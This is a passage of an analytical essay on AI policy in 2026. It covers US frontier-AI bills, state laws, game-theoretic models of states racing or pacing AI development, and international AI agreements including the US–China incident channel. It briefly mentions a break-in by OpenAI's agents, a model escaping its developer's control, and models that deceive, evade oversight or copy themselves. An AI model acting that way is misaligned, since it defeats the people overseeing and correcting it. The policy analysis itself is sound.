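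Members of Congress began writing stronger bills that autumn. In mid-September, Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI kill switch, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Senator Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators said that none of these proposals was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, but *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement on what to do.

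By December 4 there were three serious proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could require | Limits on the pace of development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | No |
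| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before any advanced model's release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Compliance with federal safety standards | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Dario Amodei asked for. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require people to keep overseeing the work, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models harmed others through unintended actions. But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in mid-2028, well after the dates in the most urgent warnings. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately, so the delay would matter less if officials were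 willing to use it.

Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and none had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act had several Republican backers when Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original version in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that this version would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Both parties had been willing to regulate catastrophic risk together, so the argument over state laws may be as much of an obstacle as disbelief in developers' warnings.

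### What happened when officials could see the danger

The administration acted faster on hacking than on anything else. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations, so they could use its hacking abilities to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Officials who had dismissed such concerns for months changed their minds. The June order came about eight weeks after the announcement, and Mythos is a likely cause because the order focuses on the models best at hacking. The administration had spent most of the previous 16 months removing federal oversight of AI.

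Later that month, the White House went beyond the voluntary order and used export control law to temporarily ban Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Garekar reports. Export control law is meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers. That makes it a reasonable tool for keeping a model from foreign hackers, but it would be of little use against a model that escaped its developer's control inside an American data center.

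Officials moved quickly again after Anthropic and OpenAI told the government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. In early December, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause, although they had restricted access to the findings. The NSA also urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, according to Hashim and colleagues. The agency's own mathematicians could check the results, so it did not have to trust the companies' forecasts or motives.

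Lawmakers also respond to harm they can see. In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the Senate then unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue.

These cases suggest that officials respond more quickly to concrete evidence than to forecasts, but such evidence doesn't always persuade them. Amodei based his September warning on a real incident, the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, yet Trump still called the danger a hoax. The administration seems to act on evidence that people could misuse a powerful tool, a risk it already believed in, and to discount evidence that the tool might act by itself.

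Existing institutions may also explain some of the speed. The United States has had an agency for codes and a law on sensitive exports for decades, so officials knew whom to call and which power to use. It has no comparable agency or law for loss of control of AI, so even an official who fully accepted Amodei's essay would have had to ask Congress for a new law or stretch an existing one.

Forecasts have led to laws as well. California, New York and the EU all adopted rules on catastrophic risk before any AI system had caused a catastrophe. But the rules took years to adopt, and the two states ended up with rules on disclosure. The June ban took only days or weeks to impose, but it lasted only about two weeks.

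### Did disbelief cause the weak laws?

The lack of a federal frontier law is poor evidence that disbelief in developers' warnings matters, because Congress hasn't passed a law on children and chatbots either, even though hardly anyone in Washington denies that chatbots can harm children. Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz both sponsor the CHATBOT Act, which would make companies offer family accounts with parental controls (Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026)). If Congress can't pass that bill within months, it would probably have struggled to pass a much more expensive frontier law even if every member had feared extinction. Disbelief may better explain why strong frontier bills appeared only in late 2026, more than three years after the heads of leading AI companies signed the Statement on AI Risk.

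The states allow a better comparison because many of them do pass AI laws. By July 2026, eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control had passed laws that year on companion chatbots or similar products. All three states with full frontier safety laws are under Democratic control. This could mean that Republicans accept that AI endangers children but not that it could cause a catastrophe.

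Party explains only part of the pattern. Democrats fully control 16 states, and 13 of them have no such law, including Connecticut, which adopted only the whistleblower protections. Legislators in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah introduced bills on catastrophic risk, some of which also required companies to publish plans for protecting children, so the idea has supporters in both parties. California, New York and Illinois are also very large markets that AI companies can't easily abandon. A small state has less reason to write its own law when California's already binds the same companies. Nobody has measured how seriously legislators in each state take catastrophic risk, so it is hard to separate the effect of their beliefs from the effects of party and market size.

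Federal pressure makes the comparison harder. Babwah Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 39 by the same date in 2025. Ten of the remaining 21 were still in session, so the final difference may be smaller. Of the Republican states, 61% had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of Democratic ones, so the federal threats don't seem to have deterred mainly Republican states. The pressure may have changed the subject of the laws more than their number, because Trump's December order said that the federal government should not override state rules on child safety or data centers. A Republican legislator who feared both chatbots and superintelligence could regulate chatbots without a conflict with the White House.

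Lobbying better explains why the laws are weak than why they are absent. Industry supplied 37% of the witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2025, up from 13% in 2017, according to Stanford HAI, while academics supplied 15%. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which failed, and endorsed SB 315, which passed. This could mean that companies can veto bills, or only that OpenAI changed its mind. But industry doesn't always get what it wants. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) presents a technology trade group's complaints about broad and inconsistent state rules, including those on chatbots, but states still passed more than a dozen chatbot laws.

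Voters' priorities probably explain the rise of laws on chatbots and data centers. Parents know teenagers who talk to chatbots, and households see their power bills. Even politicians who privately feared extinction from AI would have good reason to start with these laws. If voters are the main cause, laws on frontier AI should become more common as the public grows more worried, whatever officials think. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, so the 2027 legislative sessions will be a useful test of this explanation.

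Leaders' policies do not always follow from their beliefs about the danger. Newsom acknowledged the risk of catastrophe both when he vetoed SB 1047 and when he signed SB 53 a year later. The main difference was that SB 53 was narrower and cheaper to comply with, although his experts' report may also have made him more confident. Rishi Sunak convened the 2023 summit, but his government left office in 2024 without passing a binding law on frontier models. Trump denies the danger, yet his administration reviews models before release and has told developers to hire safety auditors.

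The best evidence that the gap matters is the list of exceptions in Trump's December order, which spared laws that protect children from chatbots but left laws on catastrophic risk open to challenge. Trump chose the exceptions himself, so slow procedures in Congress can't explain them. Politics may have contributed, since protecting children is popular with Republican voters. But if Trump had thought a catastrophe was likely, he would have had a strong reason to spare the catastrophic risk laws too, especially since they applied to only a handful of very rich companies and mostly required them to publish documents.

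## Can states cooperate if they disagree about the danger?

A government can regulate AI at home whatever other governments believe. Restraint between states is harder, because each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such choices. In a simple game between two states, both race if just one government sees little danger. But that result depends on a few assumptions, and the two governments would have much less need to agree about the danger if each could check that the other was complying with a treaty.

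### The race-or-pace game

Suppose two equally powerful states each decide whether to race toward advanced AI or pace its development, without knowing what the other will choose. If nothing goes wrong, they get these payoffs:

| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If one or both states race, there is also a probability *p* of a catastrophe that lowers each state's payoff by 20, so each state's expected payoff falls by 20*p*. The numbers are only illustrative, but it is plausible that racing alone brings a large advantage and that a catastrophe is much worse than falling behind.

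If a state expects its rival to pace, it gets 3 from pacing and 5 − 20*p* from racing, so racing is better when *p* is under 10%.

If the state expects its rival to race, it gets −20*p* from pacing and 2 − 20*p* from racing. Racing is better by 2 however large *p* is, because the rival has already exposed both states to the catastrophe and, in this game, a second racer adds no further risk.

A state that puts the risk under 10% should therefore race whatever its rival does. Two such states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both race, although both would be better off if both paced. Two states that put the risk above 10% are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so it is stable for both to pace or for both to race.

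*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, finds the same kind of turning point with different payoffs. An agreement becomes feasible at a 10% risk of catastrophe if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at a 1% risk if it is 99 times as bad. The post adds that most heads of Western AI companies take the danger seriously enough for cooperation with China to make sense. That may be true, but Trump, who would have to approve any agreement, does not take it that seriously.

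### One worried state and one skeptic

Now suppose that state A puts the risk at 15% and state B puts it at 2%. B expects 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 from racing alone, more than the 3 it would get if both paced, so B races whatever A does. A would pace if B did, since racing alone would give it only 5 − 3 = 2. But A can predict that B will race, and A then expects −3 from pacing and −1 from racing, so A races too.

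Both states lose by their own estimates. A expects −1 and B expects 1.6, when each could have had 3.

The two governments can pace without agreeing on a number, as long as both estimates are above 10%. Estimates of 12% and 60% would be enough. But raising A's estimate from 15% to 50% would achieve nothing while B's stayed at 2%, so in this game it only helps to persuade a government whose estimate is still below 10%.

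### Why two worried states may still race

Suppose both states put the risk at 15%, and each thinks there is a probability *q* that the other will pace. The expected payoffs are:

- Pacing: 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 3
- Racing: 2*q* − 1(1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1

Pacing is at least as good when 6*q* − 3 ≥ 3*q* − 1, that is, when *q* is at least two-thirds. For any other risk estimate *p*, the same calculation gives *q* ≥ 1/(10*p*).

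| State's estimate of the risk | Chance of the rival pacing that it needs |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | Impossible, since it always races |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 67% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |

A more frightened state needs less trust to cooperate, but it always needs some. That trust depends on what each government thinks the other believes. If A sees a 40% chance that B's leaders privately think AI is safe, it can't put the chance of B pacing above 60%. A will then race, even if B's leaders are as worried as A's. B may race as well if it guesses that A is thinking this way. Each government therefore has to be worried and fairly sure that the other is worried too and trusts it. Public statements, such as Xi's call for human control of AI, are weak evidence of either.

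In this game, the governments will pace only if both see a substantial danger, and even then they may not. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma", and they are optimistic that states can solve it. They argue that the race is extremely dangerous for the same reasons usually given for racing: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and states want to survive.

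*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic. In its model of a race where the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the catastrophic risk does not affect whether a player waits. A higher risk only enlarges the paper's "suicide region", where players race even though they expect a loss from racing. Similarly, in the simple game, two states that both put the risk at 15% but distrust each other will race, and each expects a payoff of −1.

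### The assumptions that matter

In the game, neither state can check whether the other is racing. If inspectors could detect racing early enough for the other state to catch up, neither could race alone. Either both would pace, for 3 each, or both would race, for 2 − 20*p* each. Even a state that put the risk at zero would then choose to pace. Good verification could therefore replace a shared belief in the danger, at least between equals.

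**No side payments.** In the example with estimates of 15% and 2%, B gives up 1.6 by pacing instead of racing alone, while A gains 4 if both pace instead of both racing. If A could check that B kept the bargain, it could pay B 2 to pace, and both would be better off. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose that the leading state share other technical discoveries if the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, this works only within a certain range of gaps between the two states. It would be an awkward fit for AI today, because the skeptical government is in the lead. A worried state that was behind would have to offer something other than better technology, such as trade concessions.

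Suppose instead that A is clearly ahead, and that if both race and no disaster follows, A gets 4 and B gets 0. If A puts the risk of disaster at 2%, it expects 3.6 if both race, which is more than the 3 it gets if both pace. It would reject even a perfectly verified treaty unless it came to believe the risk was above 5%. This is probably closer to the American position than the case of equal power, because Trump thinks the United States is about a year ahead and will win.

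**The game has a single round.** If the states played repeatedly, each could threaten to race forever if the other ever raced. If a catastrophe counted as a loss but didn't end the game, that threat would lead even the skeptic at 2% to pace, as long as it saw at least a 53% chance of another round. But the arrival of AGI might end the game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), finds that cooperation is easier when AGI probably won't arrive in the next round. Repetition therefore helps least if the most urgent warnings are right and superintelligence is only a year or two away.

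A state that paces while its rival races gets a payoff of 0, before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. That might understate the loss for a government that fears domination by an enemy. If the payoff were -10 instead, two states that put the risk at 15% would each need a 92% chance that the other would pace, up from 67%, to make pacing worthwhile. The 10% turning point wouldn't change, because it depends only on what happens when the rival paces. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, but says this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI.

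### What do recent models assume about beliefs?

Several recent models examine when states would slow down, but they mostly give both sides the same view of the danger. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to AGI. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x*, below one half, of getting there first. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

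(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in an assurance game when the left side is smaller than *c*. The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If being first is worth 10, being second is worth 2 and *x* is 20%, that gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared cost exceeds 2.4. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment of *c*, and they acknowledge that differing perceptions would change the countries' choices.

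*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) studies a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. Depending on how bad a catastrophe would be and how far one state is ahead of the other, both states pause, both race, or either of those outcomes is stable. In a fourth case, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

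Their formulas give exact thresholds for two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, when there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Each state will pause if the other does, provided it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it puts that ratio at 8.9 or more, it will pause even if its rival races.

Roussel and colleagues also assume the same objective cost for both states and leave differing beliefs to future work. But each turning point depends only on a state's own estimate of the cost, so the same formulas can be used when the estimates differ. If one of two equal states put the cost at 10 and the other at 1, the first would pause and the second would race.

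In the race-or-pace game, by contrast, the worried state races too. The results differ because a pause by one state does some good in the model by Roussel and colleagues, where the careful state might still win and so avoid a catastrophe. The race-or-pace game would behave similarly if one racer created only half the risk of two. A state that put the risk from two racers above 20% would then pace whatever its rival did. The worried state's choice therefore depends largely on whether a second racer adds to the danger. It probably does if each new system is another chance for people to lose control, but not if the first superintelligence determines what happens afterwards.

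The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now expect losing control of AI to do more harm than they used to. Its evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's since-revoked order on AI. That evidence shows growing concern among experts and the public, but includes little about the leaders who would have to agree in late 2026. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

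Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, wrote their model in response to Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down. It has two companies, but they think it might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change its speed at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the more capable company's AI gets ahead of safety research, and usually more likely as the gap grows. The result depends on how high the resulting risk is:

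- At a low risk, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not.
- At a medium risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game.
- At a high risk, pacing is still stable, but unconditional racing is not.

A high enough risk can break up the race because the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, even if its rival keeps going. Faster progress in safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less growth by staying within safe limits. Even people who think an agreement matters more therefore have a reason to fund safety research. But all of this assumes that both companies know and accept the same risk. A government that thinks the risk is low would act as if it were in the first situation, while a worried rival would act as if it were in the third.

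### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Governments that agree AI could become catastrophic might still disagree about how capable it would have to be first. Experiments on climate cooperation suggest that this kind of uncertainty is especially harmful to cooperation. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played a game in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions.

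Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. Every chip earned €0.05 for everyone in the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold, every member lost a large sum. Students first proposed a group target and made a nonbinding pledge, then decided how many chips to buy.

When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, no group contributed enough to be safe. Average contributions fell from about 151 chips to 77, although students proposed higher targets.

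In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how much uncertainty it takes to destroy cooperation. They report on 500 students, again with ten groups of ten in each of five versions. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups.

| Possible threshold | Loss | Groups certain to avoid it | Players who kept their pledges |
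| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. Cooperation collapsed somewhere between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, close to where the theory predicted. An extra expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 it earns back. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, one more chip reduces the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. The chip is therefore worth buying only if 15/*R* is at least 0.95, or *R* is at most about 15.8.

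When people know the threshold, they have little temptation to cheat, because one missing chip can bring disaster on the person who withheld it. Barrett wrote in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013) that "nature herself enforces an agreement" in such cases. If the threshold is vague, each person can hope that their own chip won't matter.

This logic should carry over to AI, since the students were not told that the game was about climate. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it, so each developer or state can tell itself that one more improvement is safe. If researchers could identify a fairly precise danger point that both governments accepted, an agreement to stay below it would be easier to keep. A treaty could also name a limit without such evidence, but governments that thought the number was arbitrary would have little reason to fear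 crossing it.

Some of the result doesn't apply to states competing over AI. The students gained nothing over one another by causing a disaster, whereas a state that races in AI may gain power over its rival. Each group also had ten players, and an agreement between two states might be easier. Most importantly, all the students knew the rules and the probabilities. Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation, but even the smallest possible loss of €10 was well above the €5.25 that a student could save by contributing nothing. The experiments therefore don't show how a leader who thinks the loss might be zero would act.

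When the threshold is too uncertain to deter anyone, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that create their own penalties, such as trade restrictions on countries that stay out. For AI, a comparable penalty might be losing access to advanced chips. This could work even on a government that doubted the danger, since it would lose the chips either way. But treaty members would have to control the supply.

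### Can more information make a race more dangerous?

Governments can race less carefully when they know more about each other's AI, according to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. Teams also range from friendly rivals to bitter enemies, who consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

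Take two bitter enemies and set *μ* at 2, so that capabilities can differ by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these risks:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, so it acts cautiously. When both teams know everything, a leader with a rival close behind takes more risks to stay ahead. If the teams were less hostile, so that each saw a rival's success as only half as bad as a disaster, the risk of disaster would fall from 42% to about 23%. Adding a third team would raise the risk from 0% to 33% even if no team knew anything.

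In that model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) therefore add a measure of how decisive a small lead is. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time when decisiveness is 6, and about 99% of the time when it is 50. They find that openness makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but cut corners on safety if they discover they are close. In their main example, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6.

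The paper uses the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of secrecy. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper uses the space race to illustrate the danger of openness, because the public launch of Sputnik pushed the United States, a close rival, to speed up. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they don't test the model because there is only one case for each combination of secrecy and closeness.

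Experts disagree about how decisive an AI lead would be. If AI soon automates its own research, a lead of a few months could become overwhelming, and showing a rival how close the race is could be dangerous. If human bottlenecks keep slowing progress, as Lambert expects, openness is more likely to help.

Openness also helps states keep an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's analysis, companies can hide new AI models for a while before releasing them. At medium levels of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheat build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Openness was more dangerous in the earlier models partly because the rivals chose their precautions once and had no agreement to enforce. Inspections are therefore safer as part of a deal to slow down than as a way for two racing states to compare their progress.

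All these results concern information about capabilities, not about the danger, so they don't imply that officials should know less about how AI might escape control. In practice, though, it is hard to reveal one kind of information without the other. The announcement of Mythos alarmed American officials, but it also showed every rival government how far ahead an American company was in hacking.

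## What have governments agreed with one another about AI?

No agreement between governments limits how capable an AI model may become or how fast its developer may improve it. Governments have promised to study the risks and meet again, and the United States and China have also promised to open a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Only some of the leaders who made these promises feared a catastrophe, so the agreements offer a rough test of how much a shared belief in the danger affects what governments agree to.

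### The AI summits

Leaders came closest to a shared view of the danger at the summit Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declarations from this summit and the three later ones were not legally binding.

| Summit | What the signers undertook | Who stayed out |
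| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Study the risks together, develop their own policies, meet again | None of the countries attending |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Work on defining when a model's risks become severe | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Pursue inclusive, sustainable and trustworthy AI | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Spread access to AI and cooperate voluntarily | No leading AI power |

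The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration agreed on how to describe the danger, but this was not enough to produce rules requiring them to restrict a model. The declaration, like the Statement on AI Risk, gave no probability, so the signers may not have agreed on how likely the danger was. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, backed government testing of models before release.

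In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific. They described models that might deceive people, evade oversight or copy themselves, and planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in Paris. This was sensible, because Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that groups cooperate much better when they know where the danger begins. But the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

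Companies promised more in Seoul than governments did. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), said they would set their own risk thresholds and not develop or release a model they couldn't keep below them. No government promised to enforce these commitments.

The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, but for nearly opposite reasons. British officials complained that the text was vague about global governance and did too little on national security. US Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

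Nearly 90 countries and international organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. It was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives were voluntary. Summit declarations gained signatories as they focused less on catastrophe. This fits the idea that governments can agree on more when they leave out the dangers, but the later hosts also invited more countries, many of which worry mainly about missing out on AI.

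That same month, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss military AI. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI weapons. The United States and China both declined. Nine months later, according to the United States, the two countries' presidents agreed with each other on a similar principle, so the two countries may have objected more to the declaration's details or the setting than to the idea.

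### New names for the safety institutes

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Ten governments and the EU later agreed in Seoul to link such institutes, and a network began work in November 2024 without China.

Over the next year, "safety" disappeared from most of the names. Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

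The American institute changed its priorities as well as its name, with officials putting misuse first, as the White House did elsewhere. Institutes that look for different dangers can still share testing methods, but they would find it harder to agree that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

### The United Nations, the G7 and the call for global rules

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which it scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts summarize the evidence on AI each year but may not prescribe policy. Neither body covers military uses of AI or can bind a government.

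Even so, when the Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel's members, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and American officials called the panel an overreach by the UN. Such a panel could help governments reach a common estimate of the danger, but its findings are unlikely to persuade a government that rejects its authority.

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention. The Council, a human rights organization that includes many countries outside the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defense and sets no limits on frontier models.

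In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing frontier AI. The code listed self-copying models among the risks to assess. At the G7's 2026 meeting, the heads of three AI laboratories spoke to the leaders in person. No binding limit followed, so a lack of access to developers can't be the main reason these governments haven't set one.

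The European Commission had reasons beyond fear of catastrophe when it called for global rules in September 2026. The EU's AI Act already binds developers that sell in Europe, and similar rules elsewhere would answer the complaint that Europe is putting itself at a disadvantage. Trump opposed global rules, and did so again in Shenzhen in November.

After the Washington summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States also asked the G20, a group of the largest economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios was objecting to foreign control over American technology, and someone who feared extinction from AI could object to that too. Trump's rejection of global rules is therefore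 weaker evidence that he doesn't believe in the danger than his posts calling it a hoax.

The US administration does sign some joint texts, reportedly including a declaration on AI with nine other countries in mid-November. According to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that countries should not divide AI along ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles.

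### How the US–China talks began

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not provide for inspections or require either side to give up any weapon it was known to have. But both governments had reason to fear that a machine could start a nuclear war by mistake, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

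Under Trump, the two governments restarted the talks because of a different danger, that non-state actors could get powerful AI models. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments during Trump's visit to China in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that it would cover ways "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (*Bessent* (2026)). Anthropic had announced Mythos a month earlier, and Bessent expected similar leaps from Google and OpenAI. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such a model, so they also didn't need to agree about AI escaping human control to pursue this goal.

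Bessent saw the talks partly as a way to spread American standards. He planned to "put in U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then take them to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead.

Chinese commentators gave the opposite explanation for the talks. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that they thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Each side could therefore take the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness rather than concern about safety.

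On September 20, during trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the discussion as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Using the trade talks allowed the two governments to discuss AI through a process that already worked, but it also meant that any tariff dispute could disrupt those discussions.

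### What the Washington summit produced

Xi's visit of September 23–25 led the two governments to promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both promises appear under a single item in CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's list of eight outcomes. The two militaries also agreed to soon sign a memorandum on crisis prevention and communication.

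Unlike some of the other outcomes, the AI promises included no numbers. China agreed to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, and each side agreed to better tariff terms for $30 billion of the other's goods (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). It would be much harder to show that either government had broken its AI promises than to check whether China bought the coal. The exception is the date of the next round, given as "in November" in the Chinese version and "by November" in the American one.

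CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. That assessment is reasonable, because even a channel with no rules would save officials from having to work out whom to call during a crisis.

The American and Chinese governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", as Berkowitz reported. Trump had already used the term at the UN that month. The Chinese list of outcomes still referred to "artificial intelligence". When reporters asked about the difference, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term and that the two sides could keep discussing it as the technology developed (Xinhua's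 *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)).

This probably makes little difference today, because US law gives "super intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" had before. But if an ordinary AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese power station, an American official who wanted to avoid an embarrassing call could argue that the agent was not superintelligent, so the channel didn't apply.

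China had previously favored a much broader approach to AI than alerts between two governments. At a press briefing on September 28, a foreign reporter pointed out that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach and asked whether China was changing its position. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun avoided the question and said the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). China seems to have accepted the narrow deal while still arguing for a wider one. Working through the UN also suits China because it has many potential allies there among developing countries.

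### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

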